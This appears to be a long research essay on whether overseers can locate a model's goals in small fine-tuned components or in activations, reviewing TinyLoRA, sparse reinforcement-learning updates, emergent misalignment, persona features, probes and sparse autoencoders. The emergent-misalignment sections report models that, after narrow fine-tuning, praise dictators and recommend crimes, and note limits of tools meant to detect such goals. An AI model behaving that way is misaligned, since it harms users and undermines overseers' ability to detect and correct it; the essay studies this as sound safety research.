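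Balancing the data for length might not be enough either. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models for responses about images, including some given only the text. Even when the test data was balanced so that better and worse responses were equally long, the text-only models scored far too well for models without access to the image, so the text must have contained other shortcuts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) corrected a reward model by reweighting its training data. Length was the most prominent surface cue in the new weights, but its correlation with them was only −0.23, so it accounted for about 5 percent of their variation. The direction of the length bias can also vary. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models strongly preferred shorter answers to mathematical problems.

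Automated searches can find some cues that nobody has specified. In *UNMASK* (2026), a search of a human preference benchmark identified length, formatting and apologetic refusals as cues. In one part of the benchmark, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant. The method could not determine whether that part had no shortcuts or only shortcuts that its candidates couldn't express.

### A preferred cue is not a goal

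A classifier may not follow any one cue consistently, so a network that follows backgrounds may be a poor small-scale model of an agent with the wrong goal, as in goal misgeneralisation. If every background in Waterbirds matches its bird, classifying birds and classifying backgrounds have exactly the same training data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on this data and tested them on both tasks. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent for birds and 36.1 percent for backgrounds. A network that always followed the background would have scored about 0 on birds and 100 on backgrounds.

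An agent also needs more from its features than a classifier does, because its moves affect what it encounters next. Retraining only the last layer of a CoinRun agent would not make it seek the coin unless the frozen features indicated which moves lead to the coin from wherever the agent is, including places it rarely visited while running to the end of the level. The agent may have learned such features, but success on Waterbirds gives little reason to expect it.

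Retraining the last layer would also require levels with the coin away from the wall. Anyone who thought to build those levels would already suspect the agent might be ignoring the coin, and could test this by watching it play them.

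## Small changes that redirect pretrained language models

Developers usually redirect a large language model by fine-tuning it, rarely by replacing its last layer, and a tiny amount of training can have a large effect. If premise 5 is true, an overseer can look for a model's goals in whatever fine-tuning changed, as they would in a reservoir's readout. The trained part can be tiny, but in most experiments it isn't near the output, and much of what determines the new behaviour was already in the model.

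### Training thirteen numbers

The usual way to fine-tune a model cheaply is to add a low-rank adapter (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two smaller trained matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The developer picks a small number for r, the rank. At rank 1, the adapter responds to a single pattern in the layer's input and adds a single pattern to the layer's output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

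Even rank-1 adapters add up to about 3 million numbers in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA, which builds its changes out of W itself. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into pairs of input and output patterns and ranks the pairs by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest pairs and computes

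W′ = W + UΣ(c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + c_uP_u)Vᵀ

The columns of V are the two input patterns, the columns of U are the two output patterns, and Σ contains their strengths. Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, so training adjusts only the numbers c₁ to c_u. For a given input, Vᵀ measures how strongly each input pattern is present, the random matrices mix the two measurements, Σ rescales them, and U turns the result into a change in the layer's output. TinyLoRA can therefore only change how the layer's strongest existing input patterns map to its strongest existing output patterns, not add new ones. Many weight matrices can share the same c's, so a whole model can have as few as one trained number.

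Morris and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

However, the starting score of 76 percent is doubtful. A table elsewhere in the paper lists 88.2 percent for this model before training and 76.0 percent for a smaller model with 3 billion weights. In that table, training 13 numbers on harder problems raises the GSM8K score only to 91.8 percent. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is better evidence. Training 13 numbers raised it from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised it to 55.2 percent.

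Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning needs fewer trained parameters than supervised training because it gives the model less information to learn. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and whatever doesn't affect the reward tends to average out. Supervised training makes the model imitate every token of a worked solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right.

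At 16 bits each, 13 numbers hold 208 bits, the same as 26 letters of plain text. That is far too little to describe how to solve word problems, so the frozen network must supply most of the information. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance.

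The effect also appears outside mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it. The TinyLoRA version kept 84 to 97 percent of the first model's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries.

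Training so few numbers doesn't require gradients. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which tries some settings, measures their scores and uses those scores to choose the next ones. In tests on ten models from four families, Bayesian optimisation generally did at least as well as reinforcement learning when there were four or fewer numbers to train.

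### One number in many places

It is easy to imagine that 13 numbers must sit somewhere in particular, but a single trained number can change weights all over a network. The two-unit network from earlier can show why this matters. Its frozen units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and its readout outputs yes when the inputs are equal. Suppose we add one trained number, c, that affects both units:

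ReLU(x₁ + (1 − c)x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − (1 − c)x₂)

If c is 0, nothing changes. If training sets c to 2, the network detects inequality instead, even though its readout is unchanged. We can then try to locate the new task by applying the change to one unit at a time.

| Units that receive c = 2 | The network outputs yes when |
|---|---|
| Neither | the inputs are equal |
| First only | x₂ is −1 |
| Second only | x₂ is 1 |
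| Both | the inputs are unequal |

Neither unit contains the new task, or even half of it. Changing only one unit produces a different task that nobody trained.

TinyLoRA works the same way on a much larger scale. It changes seven matrices in each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 transformer blocks, or 196 matrices in total, so each of the 13 numbers must affect at least 15 matrices on average. In Kulkarni and colleagues' version, every number affects every attention and MLP matrix. The same number has a different effect in each matrix because the random matrices and the strongest patterns differ.

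An overseer could easily find these 13 numbers, so the trained part is small and known, as premise 4 requires. But it isn't near the output, and the overseer would have to work out how the numbers affect the whole network.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning changes

TinyLoRA forces the change to be small, but developers often let reinforcement learning adjust every weight. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly available models before and after such training. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were the same afterwards, ignoring differences of up to 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86 percent were unchanged after about 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning usually left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

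The weights that changed were spread fairly evenly over the layers and over the matrices within each layer, except in the normalisation layers, which rescale activations and hardly changed at all. The changes were sparse but had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. This is possible because a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have full rank with only 4,096 nonzero entries, or 0.02 percent of the total, if they all lie on the diagonal. A rank-1 matrix, by contrast, can have no zeros at all, so sparse changes and low-rank changes are small in different ways.

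A full-rank update can still depend much more on some directions than others. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest rank-1 part of the change that reinforcement learning made to each matrix and scaled it up to the size of the full change. This recovered about 99 percent of the reasoning performance on average. The same method didn't work for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can therefore be described as making a simple change to each matrix, although it changes matrices throughout the model.

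Mukherjee and colleagues traced the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers also changed few weights, while a preference-learning method applied to unfamiliar text changed over 90 percent of them.

Rounding is also a large part of why most weights end up at the same stored value. Models usually store their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), this format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is roughly 0.00008. A typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000001, so a single step is far too small to change the stored value. The gradients are dense, so training pushes on nearly all the weights, including those whose stored values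 stay the same.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) accepts that rounding makes the sparsity more visible but denies that it explains which weights change. In its experiments, reinforcement learning tended to avoid the weights most involved in a matrix's strongest patterns. The amount of sparsity also depends on the threshold for counting a weight as changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight only if it moves by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By that standard, no weight changed in either of two training runs, including one that could adjust the whole model. It therefore seems too strong to call the changed weights a distinct subnetwork, since which weights count as changed depends on the number format and the researcher's choice of threshold.

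For premise 4, it matters more that the output layer has no special role. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread evenly across layers, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found more of them in the middle layers. In its comparison, supervised training changed the output layer markedly, but reinforcement learning didn't.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, tested directly whether it matters which weights are trained. They picked 1 percent of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and trained with reinforcement learning. They repeated this with 20 different random selections, which overlapped no more than chance would predict. Nearly all of them matched or beat training every weight. A random selection also did better than the same number of weights taken from only the first layer or only the last. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights,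 and the tasks were mathematics and sorting names.

The choice of weights matters somewhat. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, two runs that differed only in their random seeds had about 60 percent of their changed weights in common, against 37 percent expected by chance. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) studied a related method, in which a teacher model corrects text that the student model writes. Training all the weights gave 35.5 percent accuracy on a reasoning test, training only those that had changed in an earlier full run gave 35.1 percent, and training an equally large random selection gave 32.9 percent. Even so, two models could learn the same skill through almost entirely different weights, so an overseer who knew where one model had stored it might find nothing in the same place in the other.

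### Random changes near a pretrained model

A more extreme way to adapt a model is to change its weights at random and keep the changes that help. *Neural Thickets* applied this to language models with up to 8 billion weights. The method makes up to 5,000 altered copies of a model by adding small random numbers to all its weights, then tests each copy on a small set of examples. The best 50 copies vote on the answer to each new question. With equal computing for training, the results were mostly as good as reinforcement learning's, but voting means that the method needs far more computing to answer each question.

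Single altered models could also beat the original, and this was more common in larger models. A change that helped with one task often hurt performance on others. *Neural Thickets* attributes part of the gain to better reasoning and part to better formatting of answers.

A small experiment in the same paper shows why this wouldn't work with a random reservoir. The networks had to continue curves, such as waves and straight lines. If a network had trained on many kinds of curve, small random changes to its weights made it continue a line in many different ways, some of them close to correct. In an untrained network, changes of that size barely changed the shape of the output. Pretraining had therefore made it possible to get many useful functions by changing the weights slightly.

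However, the gains in language models may have little to do with nearby weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) froze the whole model and added a fixed random number to each token's score. Each list of random numbers makes some tokens slightly more likely and others less likely, whatever the question. The researchers tested 1,000 lists, kept the best 50 and combined the resulting models' answers by vote.

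On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 percent. Random changes to all the weights reached 74.7 percent with the same number of candidates and 80.7 percent with 5,000. In a larger comparison with equal numbers of candidates, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

Dufour and colleagues therefore attribute the gains mostly to varied outputs, a test that removes bad candidates, and a vote. For strong models, ordinary sampling followed by a vote was often about as good, while weaker models benefited more from the test. Useful specialists may still exist near the pretrained weights, but the voting results are no longer good evidence for them.

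Their method comes closer to premise 4 than anything else in this section, because the model is frozen and the only selected part acts directly on the output. But someone who inspected that part would find 50 lists of random word preferences and learn almost nothing from them about what the model can do or what it will use its abilities for.

### Bad advice and broad misalignment

Premise 5 is about goals, not skills such as solving mathematics problems. The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned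 answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) then looked for the smallest change that would do this. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a single rank-1 adapter was enough, with all the original weights frozen. It was trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour during training.

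This case supports the argument about oversight better than TinyLoRA does. The trained part is small, and the developer knows exactly where it is. It also controls the behaviour in the simple sense that deleting the adapter restores the original model. However, a developer who wanted to keep anything useful the adapter had learned would first have to separate it from the misalignment.

Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on bad financial advice, but found it fragile. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment, and further bad advice had no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could make the model misaligned again. Turner and colleagues had used abrupt turns in the adapter's direction during training as a sign of the transition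 to misalignment, but Rao and colleagues found that these turns didn't consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour.

Soligo and colleagues asked whether different misaligned models have something in common inside, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, which gives a direction in the space of activations. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, one can remove it from a list of activations x by computing

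x′ = x − (x·d)d

Adding the direction could induce misalignment, and removing the direction could reduce it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that models trained on different datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Li and colleagues tested a wider range of training data and found that this doesn't hold in general. If it did, an overseer could check one direction in every fine-tuned version of a model.

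| Base model | Training data of the two versions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The format of the training data seems to matter a great deal. Rewriting the same medical advice as code substantially changed the direction, and converting advice to code or code to advice also changed how often the models gave misaligned answers.

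Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced this rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model more than tripled it, to 15.28 percent. This was one test on one model, but it shows that an overseer can't assume a direction found in one model will work in another.

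In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared parts instead of shared directions. In three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they ranked the attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, by their connection to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced.

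| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% |

The answers remained coherent, and replacing random heads in the same layers helped less. A few heads therefore partly controlled the misalignment. But all three versions had been trained on advice, the kind of data for which Li and colleagues also found similar directions, so the result may not extend to other kinds. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning stored the misalignment in those heads, since their outputs depend on earlier layers.

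### Characters that were already there

Training a model on bad financial advice can make it praise dictators. A popular explanation is that pretraining taught the model to imitate many kinds of character, and that narrow training brings out one of the unpleasant ones. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports evidence for this from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. The feature that could best push the original model towards misalignment was labelled "toxic persona". The pretraining text that activated it most strongly consisted of quotations from morally questionable characters.

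In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models nearly restored their normal behavior. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for the text most closely connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

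Nadaf's experiments test whether fine-tuning uses such features. Before any training on bad advice, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response to read under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. From these differences, Nadaf extracted four directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, in each of four subject areas. The four sets of directions overlapped far more than random ones would.

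Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

The prevention result is weaker than it looks. The model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so it may have stayed aligned only because the training hardly worked. This objection doesn't apply to the injection result. But Nadaf studied only one model, which had already gone through instruction training, so the experiment doesn't show which stage of training created the directions.

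Another of Nadaf's results suggests that values may be hard to read from the trained part. Removing the directions from the weight updates, instead of from the activations, barely changed the rate of misalignment, which was 26.6 percent compared with 26.7 percent. A change in weights apparently doesn't have to point towards the misaligned character to bring it out. It could strengthen some other pattern that the frozen layers then convert into that character. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and none of them removed the misalignment.

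The comparison with a reservoir fails here because a random reservoir's features don't represent anyone's aims, so the readout has to supply all the information about what to pursue. A pretrained model is more like the successor-feature agent whose features included its complete reward function, so that its weights revealed almost nothing about its goal. Similarly, fine-tuning may only have to make an existing character more prominent, while the frozen weights contain that character's goals and behavior.

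Li and colleagues dispute the idea that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil character. In their experiments, the fine-tuned models gave their most harmful answers to questions that the original model represented much like the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73. When the researchers instead instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero. They take this as a sign that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from following an instruction to be evil.

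The correlations behind that average vary widely. For the evil instruction, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, and Olmo's figure is almost the same as that of its misaligned version. Li and colleagues still make a good case that the training data limits how far misalignment spreads. A model that gives harmful advice mainly on familiar kinds of questions may not have a new goal, in the sense of something it pursues across many situations.

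In their comparison, instructions alone produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers of four models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average harmfulness of 28, while those of the original models averaged 50 when their instructions told them to be evil. Inspecting weight changes could not have revealed the cause of the original models' harmful answers, because the instructions did not change the weights.

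## Finding goals in trained agents, and the need for untrained controls

A model's activations depend on its instructions as well as its weights, so an overseer could try to read its goals from the activations instead of from weight changes. The usual tool is a probe trained on the activations. Probes often succeed, but this is weak evidence that a network has learned a fact or uses it, because the same probe might work just as well on an untrained network.

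### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of d activations and answers yes or no depending on its sign. Suppose we label N examples yes or no by flipping coins. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings, and in 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of them a linear probe can reproduce perfectly:

L(N, d) = 2 [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula assumes the examples are in general position, meaning any d of them are linearly independent.

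To see where the formula comes from, add one more example. Every labelling that the probe could fit before still works with at least one label for the new example. It works with both labels if the boundary between yes and no can pass exactly through the new example, because a tiny shift then puts that example on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are L(N, d−1) labellings of this kind. Therefore

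L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1)

Cover's formula satisfies this rule and gives the right starting value, L(1, d) = 2.

With four examples and two activations, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. We can check this by drawing the examples as four points on a sheet of paper. The boundary is a line through the origin, and it passes over each point twice in a full turn. Each pass changes the labelling, so the line produces eight labellings before returning to the first.

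The count grows very quickly with d. With 1,000 activations, a probe can fit all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 examples, exactly half the labellings of 2,000, and only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200. Large language models have thousands of activations at each position in the text, so a probe trained on a few thousand examples may fit meaningless labels.

Testing the probe on new examples solves this problem. A probe that has memorised coin flips will be right only about half the time on examples it hasn't seen.

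### Facts that random features preserve

A held-out test can't tell us whether training put the fact into the network. Suppose an untrained layer contains pairs of units that compute ReLU(w·x) and ReLU(−w·x), where x is the input and w is random. A probe can subtract one from the other:

ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x) = w·x

If x consists of d numbers, d such pairs are almost certainly enough to recover x. A linear probe can then read any weighted sum of the inputs, even on new examples. For example, if a coin is the only red thing on the screen, its horizontal position is a weighted sum of the pixels' red values. A probe could therefore find the coin in an untrained agent, or in one that had learned to ignore coins.

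An untrained network of the same design is a better baseline for the probe than the raw input. In the two-unit network, a readout can detect equality from the frozen units but not from the raw input, so someone who compared probes on the two would wrongly conclude that the units had learned about equality.

This control matters most for facts that are easy to compute from the input. If a linear probe can read the solution to a hard puzzle from a trained network's activations, the network probably computed most of the solution, since neither random features nor the probe could easily have done so. Even then, the network might not use that information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

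### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to look for concepts without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a model's activations through a wide middle layer, in which only a few units can be active at once. For a list of activations x, it computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where x̂ is the copy. In one common version, f keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and each has its own direction in the space of activations, given by a column of W_dec. The copy is therefore a sum of a few directions plus a constant. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, in which case an overseer could search for latents that stand for goals.

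In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores for these latents depend on the model having learned anything. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, along with random versions of the same models. Some random versions had the weights Pythia had before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights.

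A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the latent. Latents from the random models scored about as well as latents from the trained ones in many settings, especially the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared.

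A likely reason is that text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders detect, since each word is rare and a random network may largely preserve the differences between words. Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A latent that responds to the word "deceive" could therefore get a clear description and a high score even in a model that has learned nothing about deception.

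The scores sometimes do differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap at the smallest model sizes, and they cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders revealed much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomizes part of the autoencoder instead. The study uses trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but keeps part of each autoencoder at or near random values. When the encoder weights, W_enc, are frozen, the autoencoder is much like a random feature model.

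| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of these baselines is less random than its name suggests, because it lets each direction in W_dec move until its cosine similarity with its starting value drops to 0.8. At that limit, a direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a vector orthogonal to its starting value, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

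Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. With so many directions to choose from, a sum of 20 wrong ones can apparently come fairly close to the original activation.

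These results don't refute the studies of emergent misalignment that used sparse autoencoders, because those studies also strengthened individual features, and the models' behaviour changed. But the last row of the table suggests that edits need a random baseline too.

### Why a fixed goal is hard to probe

A more basic difficulty with probing an agent for its goal is that a probe learns from examples with different labels. The coin's position differs from level to level, so a probe can learn to predict it. But if an agent always pursues coins, every activation we could collect from it has the same label, "pursues coins", so a probe has nothing to learn.

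An agent that avoids coins needs to know where they are as much as one that collects them, so finding where an agent represents a target does not show what disposes it to pursue that target. To find that disposition, researchers can compare agents with different goals, as Rajcic and Søgaard did with the weights of their small classifiers, or study an agent whose goal changes with its instructions.

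### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to move to the square marked G. Their probe took the coordinates of one square and the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and predicted what was in that square.

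Arghal and colleagues could roughly locate the goal by applying a nonlinear probe to the activations. The probe was right about 70 percent of the time, and up to 75.7 percent on 11 by 11 grids. It labelled 83 to 99 percent of the true goal squares as goals, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too. When they took only the most likely goal square on each grid, it was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on 15 by 15 grids.

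The linear probe's result of only 39.1 percent doesn't imply that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, though Arghal and colleagues take it as a sign of this. A linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates, so the activations shift the score for "goal" by the same amount in every square. This makes it hard to pick out a particular square, however the model encodes its position.

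The experiment had no untrained control. Arghal and colleagues compared probes of different sizes in a separate test that decoded the model's upcoming moves. The larger probes weren't consistently better, which suggests the probes weren't solving the maze themselves. But the goal's position is written in the prompt, and we don't know how well a probe could recover it from an untrained transformer. Some of the nonlinear probe's accuracy may not depend on the activations, since the coordinates alone are enough to identify the outer walls.

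There was also little evidence that the model used the information the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, including attempts at the positions they had probed. Copying every layer at once did change the move, but doing this at the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid.

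This study therefore supports only the "readable" sense of residing, and the probe reads the target's location. Watching the agent revealed more about its dispositions. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The probe could not have found this attraction because its labels covered only the agent, the goal, walls, open squares and padding.

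### Robots that follow instructions

Robot-control models that take instructions offer a better test, because the goal can change while the scene stays the same. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five such models in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. In π0.5, the one they examined most closely, a vision-language network processes the camera images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, generates the movements.

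They first looked for the task in the action expert. A linear method distinguished four tasks from its activations with 71.9 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Of the 1,024 dimensions, 20 contributed most, so they replaced the values of those 20 with values from a different task. The robot still completed its original task every time for three pairs of tasks and 67 percent of the time for a fourth, though it should have switched tasks if these dimensions controlled the goal.

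Grant and colleagues see this as evidence that the layer represents the goal and the movements separately, but not that the 20 dimensions control the goal. Even the separation seems weakly supported, because replacing 15 dimensions associated with movement also did little harm. The robot may tolerate small changes of any kind. The 71.9 percent result also lacks an untrained control. A random network might distinguish the four tasks to some extent too, because the robot's movements change what the camera shows.

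A linear probe can identify the type of instruction a model received even when the instruction has little effect on what the model does. In all five models, a probe could distinguish types such as correct, empty and negated instructions with over 99 percent accuracy. Yet one model completed 96 percent of its tasks in one test set with an empty instruction, apparently because the scene made the task obvious. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 attempts.

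The vision-language network gave much stronger evidence of control. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added a single direction to the activations in an early layer. They had calculated this direction from the difference between the real instruction and the filler.

| Change to π0.5 | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
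| Filler, direction for the chosen task | 113 of 150 |
| Filler, random direction of the same length | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, direction for another task | 2 of 150 |

The edit selected a goal and left the robot able to achieve it, as the "controlling" sense requires. Random directions are the right control here because an untrained robot model couldn't complete the tasks. Similar edits worked in three of the other four models, though some needed a different change at each position in the instruction. The edits only restored goals that the models could already pursue, and Grant and colleagues didn't test whether the edits could override a conflicting instruction.

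Grant and colleagues also distinguished between pursuing an object and moving to a location. When they replaced the activations in two late layers of the action expert with those from another task, π0.5 followed the other task's path in 99.6 percent of 1,968 simulated episodes. In a test with a real robot arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts with the replaced activations, but went to the object when the activations were not replaced. The copied activations therefore specified a movement to certain coordinates rather than a disposition to pursue the object, a difference that would have been easy to miss if the object had stayed in place.

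Neither kind of edit shows where training stored the goal. These models get their goal from an instruction, and the weights that turn instructions into goals could be anywhere in the network.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network with 1.29 million weights to play the game. They then trained linear probes to predict what would happen later in the game.

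To test whether the network used what a probe read, they made the smallest change to the activations h that raised the probe's output to a chosen level α. For a probe with weights p, this is

h′ = h + p max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

They then counted how often the network's action changed accordingly. The prediction score in the table is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

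| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but edits based on either rarely worked. Only edits based on the probe for box movements had a strong effect. Many of those edits that failed would have pushed a box somewhere it would get stuck. Counting an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions works raises the success rate to 82.5 percent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) independently found that altering the plans inside this kind of network could steer it.

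*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then found the plan without probes. The network's recurrent layers have 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board. In some channels, a high activation on a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction. Similar channels represent the agent's own movements, and the paper calls both kinds path channels. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet, and negative activations at walls erase paths that lead nowhere.

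When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

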